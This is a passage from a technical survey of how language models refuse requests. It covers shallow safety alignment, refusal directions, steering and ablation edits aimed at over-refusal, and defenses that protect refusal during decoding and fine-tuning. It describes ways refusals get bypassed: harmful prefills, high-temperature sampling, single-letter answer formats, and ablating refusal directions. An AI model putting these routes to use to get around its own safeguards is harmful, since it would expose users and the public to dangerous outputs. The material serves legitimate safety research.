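None of these experiments measures how much over-refusal comes from changes to the output rows during safety training. A researcher could measure this by training three copies of a model on the same refusal data: one with all weights trainable, one with only the output matrix frozen, and one with only the output matrix trainable. The comparison should use checkpoints that refuse harmful requests at the same rate, since stronger safety training tends to increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

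Existing results suggest that the copy with a frozen matrix would over-refuse about as much as the fully trained one. Madl's students, for example, learned when to refuse "restricted" requests with only the layers below the matrix trained. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used LoRA for its safety training, and LoRA setups often leave the output matrix frozen. If this setup did, refusals spread to as many as two-thirds of the OR-Bench prompts without changes to the rows that score "Sorry" and "cannot".

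## Do shared refusal openings make safety behavior brittle?

Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I" in reply to a dangerous request, it usually goes on to refuse, even if it is a base model without chat training. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making the opener likely. The weakness appears when a reply starts some other way. In simplified form,

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant start) × P(harmful rest | compliant start)

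Suppose an untrained model has a 50% chance of starting a reply compliantly and an 80% chance of continuing harmfully from there, so 40% of its replies are harmful. One developer trains only the opening and cuts the chance of a compliant start to 0.5%. Another cuts it to 5% and also cuts the chance of a harmful continuation to 8%. Both models now give harmful replies 0.4% of the time. But if an unusual prompt or sampling setting brings compliant starts back up to 50%, the first model's rate of harmful replies returns to 40%, while the second's rises to only 4%.

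### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat models of the time had mostly learned to begin their responses differently. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of chat and base models at each position in harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat and base versions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

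After its opening words, a refusal needs little training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model already assigns high probability to the words that follow an apology, so the gap y − P in the earlier training formula is large at the start of a refusal and small afterwards, and most of the training signal falls on the opener.

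Qi and colleagues add that training seldom covers replies that begin harmfully. People don't write examples that start this way and then turn into refusals, and a model that learns from scores on its own replies rarely begins harmfully once it has learned to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces shallow alignment to how models learn to continue text, and suggests that the resulting weaknesses extend beyond a reply's opening.

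Training a model to refuse even after a harmful opening does help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 dangerous requests, often with part of a harmful answer placed before the refusal. When a reply had already begun harmfully, the original model completed it harmfully in 42–57% of cases and the retrained model in 3–5%. The retrained model's general answers were almost as good as before.

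They also tried protecting the opening during later fine-tuning by penalizing large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarized dialogue nearly as well. Fine-tuning on the same data hardly affected Gemma's safety, even without the penalty.

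Later researchers have tried to move safety behavior away from the opener. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and compares this with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful reply, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and state a decision before it replies. The effects of training then spread across the assessment and peak near the decision.

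In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested a related approach, fine-tuning base models on examples that include reasoning about a request's safety before the answer or refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of harmful replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark to 6.7%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary supervised training. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the rate was 45.3%, only slightly below the 47.8% after ordinary training. A preference-training method without any reasoning did better on both, at 1.2% and 21.8%, though its training data differed somewhat. Large improvements therefore don't require reasoning before the decision, and such reasoning doesn't reliably produce them.

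### When sampling misses the opener

Sampling at a high temperature can skip the usual refusal opener even when the prompt is unchanged. The sampler divides every logit by a temperature T before softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. The table shows a made-up model that nearly always starts a refusal with "I".

| First token | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2, very unlikely tokens removed |
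|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 98.9% | 9% | 91% |
| "Here" | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 100,000 others combined | 0.1% | 90% | 0% |

At a temperature of 2 without a filter, most replies would begin with a nearly random word. Developers therefore remove the least likely tokens before sampling. This keeps the text coherent, but a reply is nine times as likely to start with "Here" as at a temperature of 1. The chance that at least one of ten such replies starts with "Here" is 62%.

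Howard and colleagues measured the effect in seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, using requests that each model refused when it always chose the most likely token. At a sampling temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average, and between 84% and 98% depending on the model and test set. For 14.5–38% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse. If every request had the same 8.1% chance of not being refused in each sample, that share would be about 57%, so the failures probably cluster on a minority of requests. Some of the gap may come from incoherent replies, which count as neither refusals nor coherent answers.

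Their remedy, Refusal-Gated Decoding, uses the shared openings to its advantage:

1. The model starts a reply with greedy decoding, and the program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token.
2. If the text no longer fits any opening, the program discards it and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text keeps fitting, the model finishes the greedy refusal and the program returns it.

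The gate raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the requests that the models didn't refuse still got ordinary high-temperature replies, and the gate added 2–4% to the typical waiting time. However, it also preserves refusals of harmless requests, and it can't block a dangerous request that the model answers under greedy decoding.

The gate works best for models that refuse in stock phrases. It missed 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals but 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Across models, most missed refusals opened with deflection, pushback or unlisted wording. Only 4.3% started as if to comply and declined later.

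Other results from the same experiments suggest that refusals don't depend entirely on the opener. In all seven models, a linear classifier predicted refusals from the vector at the last prompt token with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a classifier may partly detect the upcoming first word, as Kazei's did. But in Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the top token in the logit lens only about four-fifths of the way through the network.

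Qwen2.5-7B also often refused without its stock opening, "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of its replies to requests it had refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those, or roughly 21% of the replies, no longer matched any known refusal opening. Only about 7% of replies on the corresponding test set failed to refuse, so at least two-thirds of the replies with an unfamiliar opening still seem to have become refusals.

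*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also finds safety information beyond the opening. Partway through a reply, it inserts the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn, then reads the model's hidden states at those markers. Harmful and harmless text become easier to tell apart from these states as the reply gets longer. A model can thus continue a harmful reply while its hidden states still clearly indicate that the text is harmful.

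### Do varied openings spread refusal out?

A repeated opener could also make refusal brittle by concentrating it in one direction of the hidden state. Because training pushes the final hidden state along w_y − w̄, the pushes from different prompts all contain the row for "I" if every refusal begins with that word. A researcher can stack these pushes into a matrix M and measure how concentrated they are by its stable rank:

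stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 when all the pushes lie along one line, and it grows as they spread over more directions.

Suppose a table records only the first token of each refusal, with one column per token. Its stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. The stable rank is 1.05 if 87 of 91 refusals start with the same token, and 16 if refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

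Varied refusal openings spread the training signal well only if their rows in the output matrix differ enough. Suppose half the refusals begin with "I", whose row is (1, 0), and half with "Unfortunately". Ignoring the average row, the pushes have a stable rank of 2 if the row for "Unfortunately" is (0, 1), but only 1.11 if it is (0.8, 0.6).

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested whether this variety affects refusal deep inside the network, using the 16-layer chat version of OLMo-2 1B. One small training step on the first token of a refusal moved the vectors at layer 7 toward the refusal direction, while a step on a non-refusal moved them the other way. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Both the changes and the model's existing refusal vectors had stable ranks of only about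 1 to 3, even though each set had 60 prompts.

Labunets then paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals from a pool of 1 to 16 openings, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the training signal generally rose with the number of openings. It quickly leveled off at the last layer, but at layer 7 it was on average 2.3 times as high as at the last layer, so the spread persisted as the signal passed back through the network.

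In the main experiment, Labunets trained the same model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal numbers. Each run stopped when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all versions had similar refusal rates. More varied openings gave the refusal vectors a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and made the refusals harder to remove by intervening on a single direction.

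This is the closest existing test of whether shared output words shape refusal inside a model, and its result supports the idea. But the experiment changed whole refusal phrases, so the benefit may not come from the first token alone. The runs also needed different numbers of training steps, and Labunets found that refusals were easiest to remove during a narrow period of training. Runs with the same refusal rate may therefore have been at different points in that period.

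A second comparison, which involved no training, provides weaker evidence. Labunets used an existing dataset to choose sets of harmful prompts, some with more varied refusal openings than others. The sets with more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and removing the refusal direction had a slightly smaller effect on refusals. However, the model's own refusals of these prompts varied far less than the dataset's, so differences between the prompts may explain the result.

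All the evidence comes from one small model and one type of intervention, and Labunets doubts that varied wording would be a complete defense. A useful next experiment would compare 16 refusal openings that have similar rows in the output matrix with 16 that have very different rows. If the shared matrix matters, refusal should be more spread out with the dissimilar rows.

### A one-letter answer leaves no room for an opener

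Multiple-choice tests often require the first token to be a letter, which rules out the usual refusal opener, "I". Epifantsev and colleagues tested the effect of this requirement on hazardous-knowledge questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most open-ended runs. When they added only the answer options, the probability of "I" as the first token was about 0.5. Also requiring a single-letter answer lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the requirement had the same effect.

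Safety evaluations that rely on multiple-choice scores can miss refusal behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it mostly refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused. A high score therefore shows that the model has hazardous knowledge, but not that it would share it with an ordinary user. Because the multiple-choice answers would contain almost no refusals, Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results as well.

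They argue that a fast process for choosing a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. To test this, they switched off the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Competition from these heads therefore accounts for only a small part of the missing refusals.

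The order of events in the network also points to an earlier cause. The probability of the correct letter starts to climb around layer 15, and the heads they switched off are mostly in layers 24 to 31. Yet the vectors already differ at layer 11, where their cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.12 for open-ended questions, 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and 0.03 for harmless prompts. Competition between output words can't explain a difference that appears before the letter becomes likely. The format probably changes how the lower layers process the question.

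In Qwen3-8B, requiring a letter had a similar effect on the first token. But the difference at the refusal direction was weak and based on only 67 refused questions. Switching off the letter heads also did not restore refusal.

### Is refusal stored in the middle layers?

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusal by copying attention or MLP (feed-forward) weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

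| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| All MLP weights | 61 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 13 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The 61 refusals are strong evidence that much of the brittleness lies below the output layer, because the combined model kept its original output matrix, including the rows for "I" and "sorry". The comparison with attention is less clear because this model's MLPs have about seven times as many weights. Over-refusal also transferred with the MLP weights, although Zong and colleagues chose these harmless prompts to reveal it.

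The evidence for the middle layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues added blocks of four MLPs one at a time, choosing the block that helped most at each step. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three benchmarks. But in one search no block produced any refusals by itself, and in another five blocks tied, so the choice depended on a secondary score for other safe replies. On the 100 prompts, layers 20–23 alone produced 11 refusals, almost as many as layers 8–11.

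The blocks also interact. On one benchmark, copying six of the seven blocks gave 24 refusals out of 30, while copying all seven gave 19. This means the layers don't each store a separate amount of refusal. A developer who protects only the block with the largest individual effect could miss combinations of blocks with larger effects.

The training method also affects where in a model refusal appears. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models in three ways and tested which components affected refusal. In Llama, one late attention head mattered most after supervised training, while a late MLP mattered most after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most under all three methods.

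Copying a whole layer's vectors from one run into another had the largest effect in late layers. This is partly expected because a late vector already contains most of what determines the next token. The result is compatible with Zong and colleagues' finding, since weights in layers 8–11 could create a signal that later layers turn into words. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern with attention and later MLPs in Qwen3-8B.

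### One refusal direction or several?

If one direction inside the network controls every refusal, varying the wording of refusals offers limited protection. Arditi and colleagues argued that such a direction exists because removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later work suggests that more than one mechanism is involved. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found "cones" of directions able to control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

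*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions in three models for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

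A component shared by all the directions would explain both findings. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared component c and a component of its own, with all these components at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then the squared length of c. If the cosine is 0.5, c has a length of about 0.71, so adding any of the directions adds a large shared component.

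Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles. The choice of direction also affected the wording. The direction for humanizing requests produced replies about not being human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

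The evidence for a single control is weaker than the Gemma figures suggest. Joad and colleagues chose strengths that made models refuse nearly everything, which left the directions little room to differ. They report the same general trade-off at lower strengths. But in Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions left refusals of harmful prompts at their starting level of 50% and lowered refusals of harmless ones only from 50% to 47%.

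Most of the directions also came from subtracting the same baseline, a set of 32 harmless prompts. Any peculiarity of those prompts would appear in all of those directions and raise their cosine similarities, so some of the apparent core may have nothing to do with refusal.

Removing directions revealed more variety among refusals than adding them did. After the safety-refusal direction was removed, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusals broadly. Labunets' results suggest one reason so many refusals share a core, since training on repetitive openings concentrates them in fewer directions. Nobody appears to have tested whether more varied openings would also separate the 11 kinds.

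## Can refusal be edited without changing anything else?

No published method edits refusal without changing anything else, but several change little else on standard tests. Their side effects tend to appear on prompts unlike those the researchers used to build the edit. Many kinds of refusal also share a direction inside the model, so removing that direction to reduce over-refusal can also remove refusals that the developer wants to keep. A developer can narrow the edit by making it in a part of the model that affects fewer tokens, or by applying it only to some prompts.

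### Four places to make the edit

Suppose a developer wants a model to begin more replies with "Sorry", and let w be that token's row in the output matrix. The smallest edit adds a constant b to the token's logit:

new logit of "Sorry" = w · h + b

Adding a constant b to the logit of "Sorry" raises that logit equally in every context, including a story in which a character may be about to apologize. With b = 2, a 1% probability of "Sorry" becomes 7%.

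The developer could instead change the token's row by a vector u:

new logit of "Sorry" = (w + u) · h = w · h + u · h

The change now depends on how far the hidden state points along u, so the score for "Sorry" can rise more on dangerous requests than on requests for recipes. In a model with tied embeddings, this edit also changes how the model represents "Sorry" in a prompt.

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state. By the push rule, this changes the logit of every token t:

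new logit of t = wₜ · h + wₜ · v

Finally, the developer can add a vocabulary token that means only "refuse". It has its own row r and logit r · h, and the existing logits don't change.

The table compares these edits in a made-up model with three words. The rows are (1, 0) for "Sorry", (−0.5, 1) for "Here" and (0.5, −1) for "violin". The hidden state is (2, 1) on a dangerous request and (0, 2) on a recipe request.

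| Edit | "Sorry", dangerous request | "Sorry", recipe | "violin", dangerous request | "violin", recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the logit of "Sorry" | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Add (0.8, 0.4) to its row | +2 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Add (2, 0) to the hidden state | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Add a refusal token with row (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two edits change no other logits, so the odds between any two other words stay the same. Steering raises the logit of "violin" by 1 and lowers that of "Here" by 1, which multiplies the odds of "violin" over "Here" by about seven on both prompts. The new refusal token has a probability of 68% on the dangerous request and 1.6% on the recipe.

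A row edit can also leave a token's logit unchanged on chosen prompts. Adding (1, 0) to the row for "Sorry" would still raise its logit by 2 on the dangerous request while leaving it unchanged on the recipe. But just as a steering push can leave only a limited number of tokens unchanged, a row edit can keep the token's logit fixed on at most d − 1 hidden states, if those states have no special arrangement. That is 4,095 in Llama-3-8B, far fewer than the contexts in which the model might write "Sorry".

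A more practical problem with editing one word's logit or row is that it doesn't change the decision to refuse. A model with a lower score for "Sorry" can still refuse with "I cannot", and Howard and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often refused without its stock opening. Most methods therefore edit the middle layers, where a change can alter the decision but also affects many more tokens.

Some of these methods remove a direction instead of adding one. If a is a direction of length 1, removing it from the final hidden state changes the logit of token t by

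−(a · h)(wₜ · a)

Removing the direction a doesn't change a hidden state that has no component along it, so removal can be more selective than adding the same vector on every prompt.

### Separate tokens for separate kinds of refusal

If the model writes a dedicated refusal token before each refusal, the developer can, without retraining, set how high the token's probability must be for the model to refuse. In the example, the model refuses only the dangerous request at a threshold of 50%, but refuses the recipe too at 1%. The token's score still comes from the same hidden state as every other token's score, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. A harmless request with a higher refusal score than a harmful one will therefore still have the higher score at every setting.

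In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used refusal tokens to find directions for steering. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to write a different token for each kind of refusal, such as those involving violence or self-harm. They appended these tokens to prompts, recorded the model's vectors at the last token, and computed a direction for each category. While the model runs, a small linear classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, and its output determines whether the model is steered toward refusal or away from it.

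A second version combines the category directions into one learned operation. Alagharu and colleagues first rescale the vectors so that a few directions with large variation don't dominate, then train the operation on refusals with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. The operation also worked on other models with the same architecture without further training.

Both versions refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the baseline models. The benchmark site Wizwand lists refusal rates of 99.4% on AdvBench and 84.4% on harmful WildGuard prompts for Alagharu and colleagues' method. Over-refusal was 3.6% on XSTest and 1.1% on harmless WildGuard prompts. The site also lists 77.1% under the label "RR" for the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but closely resemble harmful requests. If "RR" means refusal rate, the model still refused most of them. The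 site lists no rates for the unsteered model, so these figures don't show how much the method improved it.

It is also unclear how much the categories contribute. The classifier alone could account for much of the improvement, since it determines which prompts get a push toward refusal, and Joad and colleagues found that the choice of direction has little effect on whether a model refuses. A good control would use the same classifier with one general refusal direction.

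The choice of direction affects the words in a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B, using requests to reveal the model's system prompt and adding the difference between average vectors for harmful and normal prompts at layer 20. Words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when the researchers added random directions. Adding a direction built from harmful requests can therefore put content-safety vocabulary into refusals that have nothing to do with harmful content.

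Adding more directions may not fully solve this problem. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tests combinations of up to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and finds that even five don't capture refusal in general contexts.

### Separating false refusals from true ones

The best-known attempt to remove only over-refusal came from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. They computed a true-refusal vector v from harmful prompts and a false-refusal vector f from harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. Both used 128 prompts and subtracted the average for ordinary harmless prompts. They then removed the part of f that lies along v. If v has length 1, the new vector is

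f′ = f − λ (v · f) v

With λ = 1, f′ is perpendicular to v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and f is (0.6, 0.8), then f′ is (0, 0.8). Finally, they removed the direction of f′ from the model's vectors at every layer and position. A developer can build this removal into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

The subtraction mattered a great deal in Llama-2-7B. The table shows the share of prompts the model answered.

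| Direction removed | Harmful prompts | Hard OR-Bench prompts | Hard XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal, before subtraction | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, after subtraction | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Before the subtraction, removing false refusals also made the model answer almost half the harmful prompts. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap heavily in this model, but enough of the false-refusal vector lies outside the overlap to be useful.

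The same method reduced over-refusal in all five models that Wang and colleagues tested. The share of prompts answered rose by 13 to 51 percentage points on the hard OR-Bench set, which supplied the data for the false-refusal vector. Gains on other tests were less consistent. Gemma 7B answered only one more of the 66 hard XSTest prompts, and two of the five models answered slightly fewer prompts from OKTest, another set of safe questions. For Llama-2-7B, the main comparison gives an XSTest figure of 42.4%, lower than in the table above.

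Side effects on general ability were small, partly because the researchers discarded any candidate vector that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. Scores on two knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most 1.1 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.2. Compliance with harmful requests on JailbreakBench rose by 2 points in three models and stayed the same in the other two.

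Lowering λ removes more refusals of both kinds. In Llama-2-7B, reducing it from 1 to 0.8 raised OR-Bench compliance from 66% to 90% and compliance with harmful JailbreakBench requests from 5% to 9%. Wang and colleagues tried to offset the rise in harmful compliance by adding some of the true-refusal vector back. At a strength of 0.2, harmful compliance returned to its original 3% and OR-Bench compliance was 45%, still three times the original rate. But the score on a science reasoning test fell from 44.9 to 41.6. At a strength of 0.4, OR-Bench compliance fell to 16%, almost its original level.

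The method may work partly because of where the edit is applied, not only because of the subtraction. Wang and colleagues build a true-refusal vector and a false-refusal vector at each layer and position, then choose the most effective one of each kind. In Llama-3-8B, the best true-refusal vectors were around layer 13, while the best false-refusal vectors moved to about layer 24 as λ rose to 0.6. The final edit can therefore differ from the true-refusal vector in location as well as direction.

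Later work shows how much such vectors depend on the data used to compute them. *Refusal Steering* (2025) tries to remove political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next model, which initially refused 92% of prompts on sensitive topics concerning China. Vectors computed as simple differences between averages worked when the data divided clearly into refused and answered prompts. With a more varied dataset, two such methods left refusal rates of 59% and 67%, even with strong steering. Methods that also used neutral prompts as a reference generalized better.

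*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a single refusal vector has a weaker effect in models that reason before answering. Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to choose what to edit, but in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found a tradeoff between strengthening refusal this way and preserving the model's general performance.

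### Does the rest of the model's safety survive?

An edit can pass the usual tests and still weaken refusals in other situations. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguished three kinds of specificity, or freedom from side effects. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it still refuses harmful requests, and robust specificity means it still refuses them when they are disguised.

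They tested five ways of steering against over-refusal in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each method on 256 examples and chose its strength using 100 more. The table shows the results for Wang and colleagues' method. The scores in the two safety columns are based on how harmful a separate model judged the replies to be.

| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on disguised harmful requests |
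|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% to 100% | 97% to 94% | 55% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% to 87% | 88% to 93% | 60% to 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% to 92% | 95% to 96% | 92% to 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% to 55% | 92% to 96% | 60% to 50% |

Safety on plain harmful requests stayed about the same or improved, while safety on disguised ones fell in every model. The other four methods showed the same pattern, lowering safety on disguised requests by 5 to 30 percentage points. The methods mostly preserved general ability. The main exception was a vector trained directly to produce helpful replies, which cut Qwen's score on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%.

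For those four methods, Goyal and Daumé had added refusals of harmful requests to the training examples, but the results were similar without them. Goyal and Daumé explain the loss by comparing vectors inside the model, where disguised harmful requests lie closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. A change that makes the model answer harmless requests therefore also makes it answer the disguised ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of vectors with thousands of dimensions, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

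In some cases, a uniform shift toward compliance would be enough to produce the pattern. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a safe reply by 1 on every harmful request. A 97% chance of a safe reply falls to 92%, while a 55% chance falls to 31%. These losses of 5 and 24 points are close to the 4 and 28 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost when the researchers steered it with a simple difference of averages. An edit can therefore look safe on plain requests just because the model started far from the boundary between refusing and complying.

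That can't explain the Qwen and Gemma rows in the table, where safety improved on plain requests and fell on disguised ones. The cause there may be the method's design, which makes the edit perpendicular to a vector built from plain harmful prompts. This protects refusals of those prompts, but not necessarily refusals that depend on different directions.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

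Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) aims to prevent this by restricting what training can change. It keeps all the training data, unlike CHES filtering, which discards pairs likely to cause problems.

The method first finds a few refusal directions at selected layers of the original model. It then freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its hidden vectors. If a module changes a vector by δ, training minimizes

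task loss + λ × average of ‖Pδ‖²

P keeps only the part of δ that lies in the space of refusal directions. For example, if refusal lies along the first of two axes and a module makes the change (3, 4), the penalty applies only to the 3, so the second component can still change freely as the module learns the task.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared this with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on three kinds of harmless data.

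| Training data | Harmful AdvBench requests refused, LoRA | Same, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Same, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 64.0% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 63.0% | 95.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard preserved far more refusals but lowered task accuracy by about 2 points. In a harsher test, after training on ten harmful examples, the model refused 25–31% of harmful requests with LoRA and at least 98% with RefusalGuard, though math accuracy with RefusalGuard was 67% instead of 76%.

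The comparison with LoRA changes the training method as well as the penalty. A better test keeps the modules the same and varies only λ. Without the penalty, the model gave harmful replies to 41% of requests. With λ = 0.1, the rate fell to 12%, and average task performance fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. Raising λ to 0.5 cut harmful replies to 7% and performance to 74.9%. Protecting the same number of random directions would show whether the benefit comes from choosing refusal directions or from restricting training in general.

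Two problems make these results less convincing. The safety measures all use harmful requests, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse more harmless ones. The math scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The harm measures also seem to conflict. After the math training, the RefusalGuard model refused 96.5% of AdvBench requests, and only 3.5% of its replies counted as harmful compliance, yet 24% received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. It is hard to see how both measures can be right.

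### Rebuilding refusal from the rows of refusal words

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) makes the most direct use of the output matrix. It targets the weakness that Qi and colleagues described, in which a model that would normally refuse continues a reply that already has a harmful beginning. Yang, Zhao and Li measured the refusal signal and found that it fades as such a reply gets longer, while the signal that the request is harmful remains detectable.

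To find refusal directions in the middle layers, they extend the push rule backward through the network. Let J be a table that describes, on average, how a small change at one layer alters the final hidden state. Adding v at that layer then changes the logit of token t by approximately

wₜ · (Jv) = (Jᵀwₜ) · v

The vector Jᵀwₜ thus plays the role of the token's row at the earlier layer. This approximation leaves out the final normalization and the differences between prompts. J-Anchor uses it as follows:

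1. It takes the rows for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and subtracts the average row of the whole vocabulary.
2. It maps these rows to each chosen layer with Jᵀ and keeps enough directions to account for 90% of their squared size. Words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" supply a single harmfulness direction in the same way.
3. It measures these directions on 500 harmless prompts and their answers to find their normal range.
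4. Just before a reply begins, it checks whether refusal or harmfulness is unusually strong. If neither is, the model runs unchanged.
5. Otherwise, it sets a target from that first measurement and restores the refusal signal when it falls too low during the reply.

Refusal-Gated Decoding checks the opening words of a reply, while J-Anchor reads the hidden vectors before the model writes the first word. It worked in three models, and over-refusal rose only slightly in most cases.

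| Model | Harmful continuations on StrongREJECT | XSTest prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% to 1.0% | 7.6% to 7.6% | 22.0% to 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% to 0% | 12.0% to 16.0% | 22.7% to 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% to 0.3% | 6.0% to 6.4% | 11.7% to 17.0% |

Yang and colleagues then replaced the refusal directions to see how much they mattered. The next table shows the share of harmful continuations on the same test, with a fourth model added.

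| Directions used | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 0.3% | 45.4% | 34.5% |
| Centered refusal rows, without J | 25.2% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Difference between average vectors | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Centered refusal rows, mapped with J | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

In three models, the refusal rows worked much better than random directions, so they carry useful information about refusal. Mapping them back through the later layers had a large effect in Llama, as one would expect if those layers transform the signal before the model scores words. A difference between average vectors did almost as well without using any token rows, but it had an advantage because Yang and colleagues tuned its settings on the same kind of test.

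In Gemma 4, random directions worked nearly as well as refusal directions, so the good result for that model isn't evidence that J-Anchor restored refusal specifically. A push in any direction might have disrupted the harmful continuation, and a nonsensical reply also counts as harmless on this measure.

The side effects depended more on when and how strongly J-Anchor acted than on the directions alone. When Yang and colleagues removed the initial check in Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on 100 hard math problems dropped from 87% to 43%, while refusals of XSTest prompts rose only from 6.4% to 8.8%. When they kept the check but used one fixed target for all requests, math accuracy stayed at 87%, but XSTest refusals rose to 42%. Testing only math or only over-refusal would have missed a serious problem in one of the two versions.

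### How to tell whether an edit is targeted

A researcher needs to measure refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests. A judge should read the full replies, not just their opening words, because an edit may change how the model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. To compare two methods, the researcher should adjust their strengths until both refuse the same share of harmful requests, then compare how often they refuse harmless ones. Otherwise, the method with the weaker effect may seem more precise.

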